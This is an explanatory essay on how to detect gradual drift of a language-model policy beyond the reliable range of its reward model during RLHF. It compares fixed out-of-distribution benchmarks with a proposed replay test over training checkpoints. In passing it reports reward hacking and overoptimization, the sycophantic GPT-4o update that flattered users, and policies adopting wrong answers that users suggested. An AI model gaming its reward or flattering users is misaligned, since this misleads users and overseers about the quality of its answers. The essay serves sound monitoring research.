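# Detecting gradual drift in a policy's outputs during reinforcement learning, compared with testing on fixed shifted datasets

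## Background: reward models, moving policies and novelty detectors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the language model then changes in many small steps to score well with the reward model. A well-known weakness is that the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and training tends to move the language model outside that range, where a high score no longer means a good answer. People who run this training or evaluate it afterwards would like a warning when this happens.

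Machine learning has many methods for detecting unfamiliar data, usually called novelty detection or out-of-distribution detection. Researchers mostly test them on two fixed datasets, one familiar and one unfamiliar. During a training run, the model changes slightly with each update, and there is no separate unfamiliar dataset.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3, is the standard early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three training steps. First, the researchers collected example answers from about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts, which produced the supervised model. Next, the contractors ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained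 a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) to adjust the supervised model so that its outputs scored higher on the reward model, using another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The model being adjusted in this last step is the policy, which defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.

A reward model gives each output a single number, but people supply only choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the two. If outputs A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

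P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the predicted probability that the labeller chooses A is 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices more probable by lowering a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same figures, because the objective constrains only differences between rewards, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out. A high score on its own is therefore weak evidence of quality.

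Reward models can be unreliable on new kinds of output partly because their training data lacks evidence about them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If the longer answer is better in every training comparison, the reward model learns that longer is better without limit, even though extra words stop helping past some length.

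More data of the same kind would not necessarily fix the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons, all between outputs of the supervised model. It converges to the best approximation of human preferences it can represent on those outputs. Once training has changed the policy, a different approximation is generally best for the new outputs, and the two typically coincide only at the first training step. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, which seems safe. It is consistent with the survey by Liu and colleagues, who report that many reward models, especially those that output only a score, still generalize poorly when the subject, difficulty or format of the material changes.

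Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check the answer, for instance by running unit tests on code. They still use one when no such check exists or when it would be too expensive.

### Policy updates and the KL penalty

At each update, the policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The next batch then comes from the changed policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against thinking of the method as supervised training with a different loss, because the data come from the policy's current distribution. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical small experiment, in which a run has 600 updates, each with 64 prompts and eight outputs per prompt. The run produces roughly 307,000 outputs,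 and each batch comes from a slightly different distribution.

Researchers measure how far the policy has travelled with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy π and an earlier model ρ it is the average, over outputs that π produces, of log(π(output)/ρ(output)). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the supervised model gives a short answer half the time and a long answer half the time, and the policy now gives a long one 90% of the time. The divergence is

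0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats.

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the order matters. Gao and colleagues also study best-of-n sampling, in which the supervised model writes n outputs and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For scale, picking the best of 1,000 outputs moves the distribution about 6 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 moves it about 10.

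Most training setups charge the policy for this distance. Instead of the raw reward r, the policy maximizes

R = r − β × log(π(output)/ρ(output)),

where ρ is a frozen model, usually the supervised one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This frozen model is the KL anchor. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence from the anchor. Take an output with reward 2.0 whose probability has risen from 0.001 under the anchor to 0.02 under the policy. The logarithm of the ratio is 3.0, so with β = 0.1 the penalized reward is 1.7, and an output with reward 1.8 and unchanged probability now beats it. With β = 0.005, the value Wang and colleagues use, the penalty shrinks to 0.015 and the first output wins easily.

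The penalty exists largely because the reward model is reliable only over a limited range of outputs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted to stop the policy from "moving too far from the range where r is valid". Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give the same reason and add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering. But the penalty discourages distance in general and contains no information about where the reward model goes wrong.

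The anchor also may not match the data used to train the reward model. For example, most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from supervised models, but some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. A monitor therefore can't assume that there is some reason to trust the reward model on outputs sampled from the anchor.

### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

A policy has overoptimized when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues showed this using human judgments. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, varying the penalty for moving away from the supervised model so that some policies stayed close to it and others moved far away. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse even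 as the reward model predicted continued gains. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a worked example of a simple mechanism that can produce this. The supervised model has three possible outputs: two ordinary ones with probability 49% each, and a poor one with probability 2%. The reward mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature, and it scores the poor output highest. The reward still looks fine on ordinary samples because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and the poor one rarely appears.

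Optimization changes that, because the best policy under the penalized objective gives each output a probability proportional to ρ(output) × exp(r/β). If we merge the two ordinary outputs into one and make the poor output's reward 0.1 higher, the poor output's probability rises from 2% to about 5% with β = 0.1, and to about 75% with β = 0.02. A validation set drawn from the supervised model would have shown almost no sign of this.

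In *Over Optimization*, Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on the subject, distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. In overoptimization, he explains, the policy improves at what the reward model measures, even on fresh prompts, but that measure is no longer a reliable guide to quality. Tracking reward on held-out prompts will therefore not expose the problem.

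Using human labels to count a reward model's errors at many points in many runs is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense with a method that most later experiments copy. They treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for validation. Finally, they trained a policy against a small reward model only and scored it with both that model and the gold model.

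The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they could fit the gold score under reinforcement learning by

gold score = d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b are constants for a given reward model. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and declines from there. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, and so a later peak. Gao and colleagues put most of the decline down to outputs leaving the reward model's training distribution. They also tried KL penalties of several strengths and found that a penalty acted much like stopping the run early: it did not improve the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

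Researchers still routinely use gold models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter gold model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. Wang and colleagues average two gold models. By the end of their runs, between 41% and 66% of the gain in training reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Gold reward levelled off rather than collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty. In one run it peaked at update 370 of 600 and then stayed flat.

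A gold model is itself a model, so its scores can differ from human judgments. Gao and colleagues concede that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, and say that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to carry over to human labels. Wang and colleagues tested their gold score against judge models from an unrelated family and found agreement on about 86% of pairs, which is decent but leaves room for errors common to all of the models. The human comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues are better evidence that the rise and fall is real, while gold models are useful for locating it precisely.

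It also happens outside experiments. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said, and withdrew it within days. According to Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down had outweighed the main rewards. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and test users liked it. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

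### Detectors, and a source that moves

A novelty detector consists of a reference set of familiar examples, a novelty score that measures how unlike the reference set a new example is, and a threshold above which it raises an alarm. A crude detector for language model outputs could take 1,000 outputs of the supervised model as its reference set, and score a new output by how many standard deviations its length is from the reference average. More sophisticated detectors do the same with richer features. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, score an image by how much it would add to the diversity of a stored familiar set, and they lose no performance when they store only 1% of the training data. *AP-OOD* (2026), a detector for language models, follows the common convention of setting the threshold so that 95% of unseen familiar samples pass.

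In a fixed test, a detector classifies each sample as belonging to collection A or collection B. *DIsoN* (2025), for example, classifies medical scans as coming from the source distribution or an unknown one. The evaluator knows the right answer for every sample, so detection becomes two-class classification, as in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), and standard error rates apply.

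Someone monitoring a training run needs to answer a different question: whether a slowly changing source has moved too far. The policy that went from 50% long answers to 90% may never have written a new kind of answer, so a detector that looks at one output at a time could miss the change completely. If that policy moved in four equal steps of ten percentage points, someone who always compared it with the previous checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) would find four small changes of between 0.02 and 0.04 nats each, although the change from start to finish is 0.37 nats.

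The monitor also checks outputs repeatedly. If its threshold passes 95% of familiar outputs, about 26 outputs in every batch of 512 would exceed it even if the policy never changed. There is also no label marking when the problem starts. Wang and colleagues could place the start at update 370 because they had gold models, which an ordinary run lacks. Without a known starting point, it is hard to define a mistake. The sensible definitions depend on whether the reward model is reliable. An alarm is false if the reward model is still reliable on the policy's outputs, and the detection delay is the number of updates, or the KL divergence travelled, between the start of the problem and the alarm.

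Those definitions depend on distinguishing a change in the policy's outputs from a failure of the reward model. Training is meant to change the outputs, and the change can be an improvement. In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. If a detector had raised an alarm because that policy's style was new, it would have been a false alarm. For the same reason, the policy's distance from its starting point is an imperfect guide to whether the reward model has failed. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can gain KL divergence in directions unrelated to the reward, while a very small but targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

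A reward model can also be wrong without drift. Wang and colleagues asked their policies factual questions while suggesting a wrong answer. The reward models scored responses that adopted the wrong answer about as highly as responses that did not, although the gold scores of the former were lower by 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations. The supervised models already adopted suggested wrong answers, and training left this tendency roughly unchanged. The reward models' error was therefore present from the first update, on outputs similar to those in any reference set drawn from the supervised models, so a novelty detector cannot detect it.

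## Fixed shifted test sets, and how to build a test that drifts

The standard test of a novelty detector uses a familiar dataset and an unfamiliar one, which usually have no labels in common. In the procedure Long, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), researchers split the familiar dataset in two, train a model on one part, and mix the other part with the unfamiliar dataset. The detector scores every sample in the mixture, and the researchers check how well the scores separate the two sources. The familiar dataset is often ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. According to *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024), unfamiliar datasets commonly paired with it include textures, handwritten digits and house numbers (the "far" sets) and photographs with labels outside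 the 1,000 categories (the "near" sets).

### AUROC and the false positive rate

Suppose a detector gives novelty scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 to five familiar samples, and 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 to five shifted ones. No threshold separates the two groups. A threshold of 4.5 catches every shifted sample but flags one familiar sample, while a threshold of 7.5 flags no familiar samples but misses two shifted ones.

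AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of shifted samples caught against the share of familiar samples wrongly flagged. AUROC equals the probability that a random shifted sample scores higher than a random familiar one. Here the shifted sample scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers report AUROC multiplied by 100.

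The false positive rate at 95% detection uses a single threshold, the one that catches 95% of the shifted samples, and is the share of familiar samples that score above it. With only five shifted samples, the detector has to catch all of them. One of the five familiar samples then scores above the threshold, so the rate is 20%. Papers differ on which samples count as positives. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) uses the familiar ones, so its threshold lets 95% of familiar samples pass, and the false positives are the shifted samples that also pass. The same ten scores then give a rate of 40%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

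### Tests with graded shifts

Long and colleagues object to drawing a sharp line between familiar and unfamiliar data. They compare the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time, where no particular grain marks the point at which it stops being a heap. Existing benchmarks draw the line by label, so "African bush elephant" may count as unfamiliar to a model trained on "African elephant", and a photograph labelled "athlete" may count as unfamiliar even though it shows a familiar object such as a T-shirt. They propose measuring how far each sample has shifted instead of classifying it as familiar or unfamiliar.

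The benchmark by Long and colleagues grades two kinds of shift. A semantic shift changes what an image shows, and a covariate shift changes how it looks, such as its style or lighting. To measure the two separately, they used CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. They trained a transformation of these vectors on texts that differed only in subject or only in style, so that half of each vector would represent the subject and the other half the style. They then took about 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K and, in each half of the vector, measured each image's distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour in the smaller ImageNet-1K. They divided each of the two distances into eight levels, which gave 64 subsets.

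They ran eight detectors on a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, using one subset at a time as the unfamiliar data. For most detectors, AUROC was nearly 40% higher at the largest semantic shift than at the smallest. They also fitted a line to each detector's results and called the slope its sensitivity.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC points per semantic level | Mean AUROC, all of ImageNet-21K | Mean AUROC, larger semantic shifts |
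|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | distance to the nearest training samples | 6.64 | 65.4 | 78.7 |
| MSP | the classifier's confidence in its top answer | 5.59 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| GradNorm | size of the classifier's gradients | 1.27 | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| RankFeat | outputs after removing the strongest feature component | 0.79 | 57.3 | 59.0 |

Seven steps at 5.59 points each come to 39 points, so the "40%" seems to mean percentage points. The last two columns matter more for choosing a detector. KNN beats GradNorm on the larger shifts but loses to it overall, so GradNorm must be better on the smaller ones. Someone choosing by scores on distant data would pick KNN, which could be the wrong choice early in a training run. But GradNorm's advantage may not be dependable. GradNorm got much worse on computer-generated images, possibly because it had relied on real photographs containing several objects at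 once.

Covariate shift had little effect in that experiment, but ImageNet-21K has limited variety in style. When Long and colleagues generated images in 51 styles, many detectors treated strong stylistic change alone as unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues found a stronger effect using 31,807 hand-checked images from new categories. At similar distances from the training data, newer detectors responded more to changes of style than to new categories, where they barely improved on MSP. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich moved two detectors' scores by almost 40% in the ranking, although the classifier's answer stayed the same. A text detector could plausibly have the same weakness and respond to a new layout before it responds to a worse answer.

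More recent graded tests suggest that one detector may not work at every distance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) sorted image datasets into near, mid and far groups and compared 22 detection scores. For classifiers trained from scratch, scores based on the raw outputs did best on near sets, and scores based on the geometry of internal features became more competitive farther out. The usual split into near and far hid some of these differences. In one case, eight detectors tied on far data under that split, but with three groups, one detector won at mid distance and two others won at far distance.

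A larger shift isn't always easier to detect. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on images with small unfamiliar marks, such as ink on photographs of skin. The skin classifier relied on reddish lesions. One standard detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, even though red ink looks more like the lesions. Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour varies a lot in the classifier's features, and that many detectors discount directions in which familiar data already vary widely. For a language model, answer length might be such a direction. If the reference outputs range from one line to two pages, such a detector would give little weight to a steady increase in length.

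The steps of a graded test may also involve different kinds of shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) orders its tests by quantities such as the curing age of concrete or the speed of a ship. At the hardest level, the inputs in two of its datasets overlap with the training inputs, but the relation between input and outcome changes. A detector that uses only inputs could miss that change.

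Language-model researchers have built graded sets as well. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) arranges 44,785 benchmark problems by semantic distance from a training cluster. Models fine-tuned on that cluster became more accurate on nearby problems and less accurate on distant ones. The experiment did not test a detector, but the sorted problems could serve as graded test data for one.

### Reward models on fixed shifted data

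LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran the fixed test on a reward model in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took pairs of English summaries that people had compared and translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German to create shifted versions. The reward model agreed with the human choice on 72.3% of the original pairs, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated summaries and 64.4% with both translated.

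They also tried to detect the shift with an energy score, which for two outputs with rewards r(A) and r(B) is

−log(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

A higher value means less familiar text. For translated summaries, the AUROC was 72.8 and the false positive rate at 95% detection was 71.5%. This is a poor result, because a human reader would notice a change of language at once.

The formula also makes outputs with higher rewards look more familiar, which is a worse problem for anyone monitoring a training run. If both outputs have reward 1, the score is −1.7, and if both have reward 3, it is −3.7. The detector had some success with translations because the reward model mostly gave them lower rewards. Reinforcement learning raises rewards, so a policy exploiting the reward model's errors would look more and more familiar. A detector can therefore pass a fixed test even if its score would move in the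 wrong direction during training.

LeVine and colleagues also made a graded version by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. Small shifts reduced the reward model's accuracy faster than its confidence, and its confidence fell to match only at large shifts. The reward model was therefore most overconfident at small shifts, which a drifting policy reaches first. The researchers caution that random word changes don't represent any real shift, and at the largest shifts it's unclear whether the human preferences still apply.

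Newer fixed tests use more realistic changes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tests reward models on paraphrased and translated answers and, separately, on new subjects such as mathematics and code. *RMGAP* (2026) pairs four answers in different styles with prompts that each call for one of them, using three phrasings per style. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent open reward model, ordered 70% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

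*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of fixed tests. Reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on its predecessor, yet their scores correlate strongly with how useful they are in best-of-n sampling and PPO training. A developer choosing a reward model before a run should probably use a test like this. But the benchmark gives each reward model a single score, which can't be used to predict the update at which a particular policy will leave the range where that reward model works.

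### What a fixed score leaves open

A detector's score on a distant dataset is a poor guide to how it responds to a small change in the mixture of outputs. A detector might separate some new kind of answer perfectly from the reference set, with an AUROC of 1. If 5% of the policy's outputs at one checkpoint are of the new kind and the rest are just like the reference, the AUROC between that checkpoint and the reference set is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.525, close to the 0.5 of random guessing.

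The detector can still be useful. With a threshold that passes 95% of familiar outputs, it would flag about 50 of 512 outputs at this checkpoint instead of the usual 26, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. AUROC measures how well the detector separates individual samples, whereas monitoring requires judging whether the whole distribution has shifted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the related point that an outlier may come from a sparse region of the familiar distribution, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the distribution has shifted.

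Scores on fixed test sets also don't show how the risk of a false alarm grows with repeated checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 independent checks have a 63% chance of at least one. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) studies this problem by running five common detectors on census income data over simulated 30-day monitoring periods, with and without gradual drift. Its practical concern is that engineers who get too many alerts start to ignore them or switch them off.

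A fixed dataset also can't measure detection delay, because nothing in it changes over time. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) reports two slow-drift simulations in which one monitor had the same detection rate, 96.2%, but an average delay of 189 samples in one and 1,919 in the other.

Still, fixed sets are cheap, their labels are known, and anyone can repeat the test on exactly the same samples. Comparing 20 detectors takes a few hours of scoring, whereas a test that drifts needs complete training runs. Researchers can also make fixed sets harder when detectors start to do too well. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this by drawing familiar and unfamiliar categories from the same image collection. It makes sense to use fixed sets to eliminate weak detectors, preferably on near data, before paying for training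 runs.

### A test that drifts

A test for drift should put the detector in the position of someone monitoring a live run. It could go as follows.

1. Train several policies and save ordered checkpoints, say every 10 updates. Some runs should overoptimize and others should stay healthy. Each recipe needs several random seeds, because *SimHack* (2026), a study that predicts when policies begin to exploit their reward, finds that the starting point depends on both the training recipe and chance.

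2. Make sure that the healthy runs travel about as far as the overoptimized ones. Otherwise a detector that measures only distance will look excellent. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which tests a detector of harmful shift in models for tabular data, finds that small harmless shifts cause few alarms but large harmless ones do set it off. One way to get a healthy run that travels far is to train the policy directly against the gold reward model. The tester still has to check that the ordinary reward model is reliable on the resulting outputs.

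3. At every checkpoint, sample outputs for the same held-out prompts and score them with both the reward model and the gold model.

4. Mark the update at which reliability is lost, using a rule written down in advance. For example, the onset could be the first of three consecutive checkpoints at which the two models agree on fewer than 65% of pairs. The mark must depend on the reward model's errors and not on how much the outputs have changed. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows why: in its simulation a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while monitors that used no labels gave no reliable signal. If the tester had defined the onset by visible shift, that failure would not have counted as one.

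5. Hide the gold scores, the onset and the length of the run. The detector may use only what a live monitor would have, such as the outputs and the ordinary rewards. Choose its settings on separate runs.

6. Replay the checkpoints in order, and require a decision at each one before revealing the next. Record the first alarm in each run.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to this design. It supplies training runs with reference onsets and scores a language-model agent on recovering them from raw logs. According to the paper, a single answer may look fluent, and the policy's shortcut becomes visible only when early and late checkpoints are compared. The agent inspects widely spaced checkpoints first and then narrows the search. This is useful for investigating a finished run, but a live monitor has no later checkpoints,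 so it isn't allowed in step 6.

Suppose a tester replays six runs of 600 updates each and gets these results.

| Run | Reliability lost at update | First alarm at update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 340 | detected, delay 40 |
| B | 370 | 400 | detected, delay 30 |
| C | 420 | none | missed |
| D | 450 | 200 | false alarm |
| E | never | none | correctly silent |
| F | never | 500 | false alarm |

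Two of the six runs had a false alarm. Three runs reached the onset without one, and the detector caught the drift in two of them. The average delay over those two detections is 35 updates, but this leaves out run C, which the detector missed. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) counts a miss as an infinite delay and reports the median over runs without a false alarm, which here is 40 updates. This is better practice because a detector that catches only the easiest cases can have short delays, as *When Your Model Stops Working* warns. The tester should also give delays in KL divergence, since one policy may change much more than another in 40 updates.

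The start of the drift should also vary, because some detectors may react more slowly after a long period without drift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* starts its simulated changes anywhere from round 0 to round 4,000 and repeats each configuration 100 times. That many language-model training runs would be too expensive, but a tester can lengthen the period without drift, with no extra training, by drawing more batches from an early checkpoint before starting the replay.

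The number of runs is the main limitation. If a detector raises no alarms in 20 healthy runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% per run, at 95% confidence. Saving more checkpoints from the same runs won't help much, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar.

### EvalStop: stopping a run as a detection problem

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden labels and replay in a simulated computing platform where many users fine-tune language models on shared processors. To stop runs that have begun to overoptimize, it ends a run after two consecutive declines in its score on a downstream evaluation, and keeps the best checkpoint. EvalStop uses a direct measure of quality and is not a novelty detector, but the same test method would suit a novelty detector.

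In the main experiment, 80% of 200 simulated jobs use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Of those, 60% overoptimize, meaning that quality peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then falls. In the others, quality keeps rising, with some noise. The stopping rules are not given these labels. EvalStop caught 99.3% of the overoptimizing runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were overoptimizing.

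One comparison rule stops every reinforcement-learning run halfway through. It wastes the least computing time of all the rules, but only 57% of the runs it stops are overoptimizing, which is their share of all the runs. Another rule stops a run when its training loss levels off and catches 38% of the overoptimizing runs.

Zhang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 64.5% on healthy reinforcement-learning runs for the rule that stops everything. That rate should be 100%, so the denominator probably includes the jobs that don't use reinforcement learning. Correcting for this raises EvalStop's rate from 1.5% to about 2.3%, and the training-loss rule's rate from 24.7% to about 38%. The training-loss rule's detection rate is also 38%, so it does no better than stopping runs at random.

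Detection can also be slow even when the detection rate is high. By default, EvalStop evaluates every 15% of training and requires two declines. If quality peaks at 60%, the declines appear at 75% and 90%, so in a run of 600 updates, detection would come 180 updates after the peak. Evaluating every 5% raised the share of planned computing time saved from 10% to 24%. Requiring four declines instead of two almost disabled the rule, since few runs have four evaluations left after the peak.

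EvalStop caught 89% of the overoptimizing runs when noise in the evaluation score had a standard deviation of 0.05, and 70% when it was 0.12. Zhang and colleagues assume that errors at different checkpoints are independent, and they expect more false alarms if the errors are correlated.

The greatest weakness is that the training curves are synthetic. Every bad run has a clear peak followed by a fall of 10% to 30%, which is the pattern the rule detects. In the gold-model experiments by Wang and colleagues, quality levelled off while reward kept rising. A rule that requires two declines could miss this plateau or respond only to noise. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is replay on real training records.

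## How the policy moves, and when the reward model stops being reliable

Whether hundreds of small updates add up to a large change in the policy depends mostly on whether they push it in the same direction.

### How small steps add up

Suppose each output is a single number, which the policy draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, and training only moves the mean. For two such distributions with means m and k, the logarithm of the probability ratio at an output x is

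(x − k)²/2 − (x − m)²/2.

If x comes from the first distribution, (x − m)² averages 1 and (x − k)² averages 1 + (m − k)². The KL divergence is the average of the whole expression:

KL = (m − k)²/2.

An update that moves the mean by 0.02 therefore gives a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats from the previous one, and over 500 such updates these divergences sum to 0.1 nats. But if all 500 updates raise the mean, it ends up 10 from where it started. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then 10²/2 = 50 nats, which is 500 times the sum of the divergences between successive policies.

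Suppose each update independently moves the mean up or down at random. The square of the total movement equals the sum of the 500 squared steps plus twice the sum of the products of every pair of different steps. Because the directions are independent, the products average zero. The squared movement therefore averages 500 × 0.0004 = 0.2, and the expected KL divergence from the start is 0.1 nats. The same holds in many dimensions if each step takes an independent random direction. If all the steps go in the same direction, every product is positive, and the 124,750 pairs account for 49.9 of the 50 nats.

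Real training falls between updates in random directions and updates that all point the same way, but even a weak shared direction eventually accounts for most of the KL divergence. If a tenth of each step's length lies along a shared direction and the rest is random, the expected KL divergence after 500 updates is 0.6 nats, of which the shared part contributes 0.5.

Optimizing for a reward provides such a direction. If the reward is g times x, for some constant g, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the mean is g, whatever the mean is. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of g, and over many batches the noise largely cancels while the steps along g add up. A language model's gradient changes as the policy moves, but the reward model stays fixed during the run and each step is small, so consecutive updates should share much of their direction.

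A KL penalty limits the movement without changing its direction. In this example, the penalized reward is highest when the mean is g/β, and the steps shrink as the mean approaches that point, so neighbouring checkpoints eventually hardly differ. With g = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy settles at a mean of 10, again 50 nats from the starting policy.

### Evidence from training runs

Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. Steps in one direction would produce this pattern, whereas independent steps of constant size would make the divergence grow in proportion to the number of updates. PPO itself discourages the policy from moving far from a recent version, so the growth could have been faster without that constraint.

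*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The paper's explanation is that for small changes in the policy, reward varies linearly with the change while KL divergence varies with its square. The normal example follows the same pattern because its reward is g times the mean and its KL divergence is half the square of the mean.

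More recently, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, recorded the log-probability that each later checkpoint gave to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed set of reasoning texts written by the base model. They did this in 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three training algorithms. In every setting, a straight line against the update number explained more than 70% of the variation in the typical token's log-probability. For example, "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "earlier" and "alternatively" became less likely. Tokens whose probabilities changed more tended to follow a line more closely.

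The 70% figure is weaker evidence of a persistent direction than it appears, because a straight line fitted to a pure random walk explains a little over 40% of the variation on average. For the model's weights, the share of variation explained was concentrated near 80% under reinforcement learning and around 40% under supervised training. That contrast is better evidence of a persistent direction than the 70% figure alone.

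Wang, Liu and colleagues ruled out some obvious causes. The pattern persisted when they raised the learning rate tenfold, used a simpler optimizer, or started from a base model with no supervised training. They attribute it to noise in the training signal. When every token in an answer gets credit for the final result, only frequent patterns of success remain after averaging over samples. They also prove, under the simplifying assumption that the model stays close to its starting point, that the gradient stays close to a fixed direction, which is the average gradient of successful answers at the start. Similarly, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the dominant component of the weight change grows almost linearly, with a straight line explaining over 96% of its variation.

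Wang, Liu and colleagues studied runs that used automatic checks of the answers instead of a reward model. A fixed reward model probably has the same effect, especially since Gao and colleagues found the quadratic growth in runs against reward models. But nobody seems to have repeated the token-by-token measurement with a reward model.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

Nobody can list every possible output of a language model, so developers estimate KL divergence by averaging the log-ratio, log(π(output)/ρ(output)), over a sample of the policy's outputs. This estimator, often called K1, is unbiased, so its errors average out over many repetitions. But as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) explains, it can come out negative, although the true divergence can't. For the policy that moved from 50% long answers to 90%, the true divergence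 is 0.37 nats. Each long answer contributes 0.59 to the average and each short one −1.61. If three of ten sampled answers are short, the estimate is −0.07, and there is a 7% chance of drawing three or more short answers.

Small steps are much harder to measure. For one update in the normal example, the log-ratio averages 0.0002 but has a standard deviation of 0.02. With 512 outputs, the standard error of K1 is about 0.0009, more than four times the average it estimates.

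Another estimator, K3, works better here. With r = ρ(output)/π(output), it is

K3 = average of (r − 1 − log r).

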